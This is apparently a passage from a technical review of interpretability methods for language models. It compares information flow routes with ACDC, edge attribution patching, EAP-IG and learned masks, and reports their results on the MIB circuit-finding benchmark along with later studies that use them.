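Ferrando and Voita argue that, until the last three layers, Llama 2 treats the first period in a text like the beginning-of-text token, a marker placed before the text. For example, one head in layer 18 divides its attention between the marker and the first period. The same thing happened with the period in "St. Thomas", which doesn't end a sentence.

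Many heads attend strongly to the beginning-of-text token, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to copy. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that the sink keeps the model from mixing information from different tokens too much. Removing the beginning-of-text token from a model trained with it eliminated the sink and greatly reduced performance. Models trained without that token formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first.

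An ordinary token can therefore serve as a sink, which makes the claim about periods more plausible, but those experiments did not test periods. In their preprint, Ferrando and Voita mention that the cause may be an early feed-forward block writing into a particular part of the residual stream, a possibility they take from concurrent work by Nicola Cancedda. They left open whether the behaviour leads to errors in the model's generated text.

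### Heads for code, other languages and arithmetic

Ferrando and Voita looked for specialised components by comparing each component's average importance on C4 with its average importance on other datasets, again using 1,000 sentences for each. The other datasets contained code from GitHub, translated sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish, and addition and subtraction problems.

The most important heads differed between code, non-English text and addition, and some of them had low scores on C4. Addition and subtraction mostly shared the same heads, but a few were active for only one of the two. Ferrando and Voita suggest that these might be involved in the reasoning itself. That is speculative, since the heads could instead be responding to differences in the problems' wording or symbols. Ferrando and Voita found no heads specific to a single language, perhaps because the training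 data contained too little text in each.

On arithmetic, the importance of the feed-forward blocks fell to zero in some layers. These blocks may still have removed information from the residual stream, because the formula gives zero importance to a block that only does that.

Ferrando and Voita then checked what some of the specialised heads write. Singular value decomposition breaks a head's fixed matrix, W_V · W_O, into a ranked series of simpler operations:

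x · W_V · W_O = Σ_i (x · u_i) σ_i v_i

Here x is the normalised vector at the source token. The head writes more of the output direction v_i when x points more strongly along the input direction u_i, and σ_i scales the amount. Applying the unembedding matrix to v_i, as the logit lens does to the residual stream, shows which tokens that direction represents.

| Head | Important for | Some of the top tokens |
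|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 17 | Code | "return", "returns", "function" |
| Layer 17, head 25 | Code | "iOS", "Xcode", "java", "android" |
| Layer 23, head 6 | Non-English text | "immagini", "pour", "会" |
| Layer 13, head 17 | Non-English text | "Sydney", "Queensland", "Indones", "£" |

The tokens fit the domain well for the first three heads. This is useful support because the check uses only the model's weights, while the importance scores come from running the model on text. The fourth head is less convincing. Ferrando and Voita describe its tokens as related to places and currencies, but "Sydney" and "Queensland" are weak signs of non-English text.

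The lists also cover only a selection of heads and directions, with no unspecialised heads for comparison, so it is unclear how often a random head would produce an equally neat list. It is also unclear from the lists whether a head raises or lowers the scores of these tokens. Reversing the signs of both u_i and v_i leaves the equation unchanged, so the effect depends on the vector the head copies. A more direct test of specialisation would be to switch off the heads for code and measure the model's predictions on code and ordinary text.

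## How the method compares with other automated ways of finding circuits

When Ferrando and Voita compared their method with patching, other researchers had already found ways to estimate patching's results with less computation. These estimates have since become a common choice for finding circuits. They score an edge by its effect on the model's output, whereas Ferrando and Voita's method scores an edge by how much it contributes to the vector it feeds into.

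### What the other methods compute

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the whole model and works from the output back to the input.

1. Take an edge into the current component and replace the value it carries with the value from a contrast prompt.
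2. Run the model and measure how far its predictions are from those of the intact model.
3. If the distance has grown by less than a set amount, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the other edges into that component, then move on to the next component.

The distance is usually the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Because removed edges stay removed, ACDC can detect some backups. If either of two edges would be enough, it removes the one it tests first and keeps the other. The result can therefore depend on the order of testing, as Conmy and colleagues observed in one case.

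On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and all 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. But ACDC is slow, and its results were very sensitive to the choice of contrast prompts.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the following approximation:

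effect of patching an edge ≈ (value on contrast prompt − value on original prompt) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the chosen output measure, such as the logit difference, responds to a tiny change in the value. One backward pass gives the gradients for every edge, so EAP needs only that pass and two forward passes. The user then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

Syed and colleagues tested how well EAP recovered known circuits for IOI, greater-than and the completion of Python documentation. It did better than ACDC on two of the three tasks. Its estimates were not very accurate, and on the documentation task they explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patching. The result improved when the researchers ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept.

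One source of error is that a gradient only describes what happens close to the original value. As a simplified example, suppose a head outputs the number 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. The logit difference rises one for one with this number up to 3.5, then stays flat. Patching would lower the logit difference by 3.5, but the gradient at 5 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

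In their study of faithfulness, Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. At 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6, so the estimate is 5 × 0.6 = 3. In a language model, EAP-IG blends the initial token vectors of the two prompts and lets the model compute everything else from the blend. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough. A variant, EAP-IG-activations, blends the outputs of components instead, which takes longer because it repeats the process for each layer.

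A fourth approach learns a mask, which gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the edge's normal value to keep. Training adjusts these numbers to keep the predictions close to the full model's while switching off as many edges as possible. This accounts for interactions between edges but requires a training run for each task and a lot of memory.

| Method | What determines an edge's score | What the user supplies | Computation |
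|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | Closeness to the vector it helps to form | Any text | One forward pass |
| ACDC | Effect of patching it, given earlier removals | Contrast prompts | One forward pass per edge tested |
| EAP | Gradient estimate of the effect of patching | Contrast prompts and an output measure | Two forward passes, one backward |
| EAP-IG | The same, with the gradient averaged over several points | Contrast prompts and an output measure | About five times as much as EAP |
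| Learned masks | Training for accuracy and small size | Usually contrast prompts, plus training examples | A training run |

### The claim of a hundredfold speed-up

Ferrando and Voita report that finding the IOI routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, while ACDC took 8 minutes on a single GPU, or 96 times as long. The ACDC time comes from Conmy and colleagues' results, so the two runs may have used different hardware, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

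The comparison doesn't apply to EAP, which Syed and colleagues published four months before the routes preprint. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so EAP should need roughly four times as much computation as the single forward pass used to find the routes. EAP-IG with five steps might need 15 to 20 times as much. These estimates are rough because Ferrando and Voita didn't time EAP or EAP-IG, and the routes also require some arithmetic after the forward pass.

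Manvi and Tajreen also compared their similar method with a slow baseline, patching every head in GPT-2 Small one at a time. This takes 145 passes instead of one, and they again found a difference of about a hundredfold.

A more lasting advantage of the routes is that they require no preparation, whereas EAP still needs a contrast prompt and a choice of which output difference to measure.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

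*MIB*, the benchmark that classes the routes as non-causal, provides the most direct comparison. It covers four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Not every model can do every task, which leaves 11 combinations of model and task.

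To score a circuit C, *MIB* runs the model with every edge outside C set to its value from a contrast prompt. It then measures m, the logit difference between the correct answer and an alternative, and calculates:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which all edges have contrast values. A faithfulness f of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's preference for the correct answer, and 1 means it recovers all of it. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce this preference.

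*MIB* calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plots f against size. It summarises the curve with two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so the score rewards circuits that favour the correct answer even more than the model does.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. The best score is 0, so this penalises both falling short of the model's preference and exceeding it.

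The two largest circuits contain 50% and 100% of the edges, and *MIB* joins their scores with a straight line. A method that recovers nothing with half the edges or fewer therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because f rises from 0 to 1 along that line. Random circuits score close to these values.

The table shows CMD on the public test set. "EAP (mean)" is a version of EAP that finds the circuit using average values instead of contrast prompts, and "EAP-IG" is the version that blends the initial token vectors.

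| Task and model | Routes | Random | EAP (mean) | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
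| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| ARC (easy), Gemma-2 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| ARC (challenge), Llama-3.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The routes beat random circuits in 8 of the 11 cases, but by more than 0.25 in only three. EAP-IG beats the routes in every case. The IOI results are especially disappointing because Ferrando and Voita found a good overlap with the known circuit on this task. The routes do much better than chance on IOI in GPT-2, but they recover almost nothing in the three newer models.

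On a private test set, the routes beat random circuits in 9 of the 11 cases. The extra win came from the harder ARC questions, where their CMD improved from 0.76 to 0.53. A change that large between two samples of the same task suggests that small differences in the table don't mean much.

The routes did best on arithmetic in Llama-3.1, where their CPR was 0.89, compared with 0.55 for ordinary EAP and 0.99 for EAP-IG. *MIB* doesn't explain why they did best on this task.

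CPR generally puts the routes at a disadvantage because their scores have no sign. EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, which is only possible if its circuits leave out components that lower the correct answer's score. In 9 of the 11 cases the routes' CPR and CMD add up to 1, as they would if the circuits never exceeded the model's own preference for the correct answer. CPR therefore adds little information about the routes beyond CMD.

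*MIB* also includes a small transformer that its developers trained to carry out a known IOI circuit, so they could check edge scores directly against that circuit. The measure is AUROC, the probability that an edge in the circuit scores higher than an edge outside it. The routes and EAP-IG tied at 0.71, while EAP-IG-activations reached 0.81. The result is encouraging for the routes, but it may not carry over to ordinary models. It comes from one artificial model with six layers, on which actual patching scored 0.28, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

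### How fair the test is to the routes

*MIB* tested an adapted version of the method on a different kind of graph from the ones Ferrando and Voita draw. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, without separate copies for each token position, and an edge runs from one component's output to the input of any later component. The adapted formula measures how close the earlier component's output is to the later component's whole input. It doesn't divide a head's output by source token, so information from "Mary" and "store" is counted together.

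All the heads in a layer take the same residual stream as input, so the adapted formula must give an earlier component the same importance for every head, even if only one of them uses that component's output. EAP can score these edges differently because each head has its own gradient. The original routes don't specify which later head uses a piece of information, so the benchmark partly tests them on something they were not designed to show.

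For most methods, *MIB* selects the edges with the highest scores. This doesn't work for information flow routes, because the importances at each node add up to 1, so edges into a node with few inputs tend to score higher. For the routes, *MIB* uses a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far. This guarantees a connected circuit but still compares scores from different nodes. Ferrando and Voita instead apply a fixed threshold at each node.

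Scoring with contrast prompts also puts the routes at a disadvantage, because their many generic components take up part of the allowed circuit size but can't improve the circuit's score. Ferrando and Voita subtracted these components from their IOI results, but *MIB* did not.

The results for EAP (mean) suggest that contrast prompts explain only part of the gap. Like the routes, this version finds circuits without contrast prompts, yet its CMD is better in all 11 cases. It does use information that the routes don't, since its gradients come from the logit difference between the two answers *MIB* compares. On CPR, however, the routes beat EAP (mean) in 7 of the 11 cases, so which method does better depends on the score.

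The benchmark is good evidence that EAP-IG is better at finding the edges that determine a model's choice between two given answers. It is weaker evidence about whether the original graphs correctly show what a head copied and from where. One could test that by removing individual token-to-token connections and comparing the resulting damage with their importance scores.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists an average CPR of 0.40 for the routes, compared with 0.27 for random circuits, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 2.13 for its own method, GIM. Its scores for the routes all match those in *MIB*, so the routes were apparently not tested again.

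GIM addresses a form of self-repair inside attention. If two tokens carry the same information and each gets half of a head's attention, suppressing one shifts the attention to the other and the output stays the same. Both patching and gradients then make each token look unimportant. GIM adjusts the gradients to estimate the effect of suppressing several tokens together. Like Ferrando and Voita's method, it holds the normalisation factor constant. Their method also holds the attention weights constant, a simplification that Edin and colleagues warn can discard crucial information.

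### What researchers use in practice

Some researchers have chosen information flow routes because they couldn't construct suitable contrast prompts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, studied whether models use the same components for English and Chinese. An English prompt can contrast "walk" with "walked", but the Chinese verb doesn't change in the past tense, so there is no equivalent pair. Using the routes in a small Qwen model, they found that a head that copies the verb was active in both languages. Another head, which promotes past tense forms, was often active only in English.

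Zhang and colleagues also applied the routes to IOI in BLOOM, a multilingual model. The heads' activation frequencies on IOI correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese, compared with 0.48 between IOI and the past tense task in English. They then used path patching to identify the important heads' roles, which were also very similar in the two languages. They relied on both methods for most of their claims, and note that the routes tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components.

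*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) used information flow routes mainly because they take less computation to find. It studied how OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, learns facts. Hakimi and colleagues extracted routes at every token position they studied, in 40 training checkpoints and the final model. The number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General-purpose heads appeared early, and heads specific to particular relations or facts became more common later.

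They thought EAP and EAP-IG would take too much compute to run on this many checkpoints. Finding the routes does take less compute, but *MIB* shows that EAP-IG is practical for a single model of similar size. The counts come from importance scores, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that more heads affect the answer.

Recent work on circuits for a specific task more often builds on EAP-IG. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on *MIB*, in which three teams submitted methods for finding circuits. One team combined scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG with a learned mask that started from EAP-IG scores. This raised the CPR on IOI in GPT-2 from 1.85, with EAP-IG alone, to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign across samples. The third scored whole paths through the model instead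 of single edges. The published results do not include information flow routes.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt changes a model's numerical estimates. They compared four kinds of attribution patching on Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and chose EAP-IG because it was the most consistently faithful. They did not test information flow routes. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, name ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG as the methods that have automated the search for circuits, and try to automate the next step, explaining what the components do. Their best agent assigned the right type of role to 79% of components in small models with known circuits.

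### Graphs of learned features

Another approach uses learned features as the nodes of the graph. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that describes an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and a feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes attribution graphs built from these features, in which an edge can connect concepts such as translation or refusal. Information flow routes show that a head carried something from "Mary" to "to", but identifying what it carried takes a further step, such as the word lists in Meta's tool. The detail that features add depends on their quality, and *MIB* found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than the raw entries of a vector for locating specific concepts. Using fewer features also does not guarantee a simpler circuit. Elimadi (2026),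 in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained a version of GPT-2 Small to resist small disturbances to its input, and it had 26% fewer active features on IOI than a normally trained version. With EAP-IG, its circuit needed 1,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness, compared with 4,000 for the normal version, but both needed 1,000 to reach 85%.
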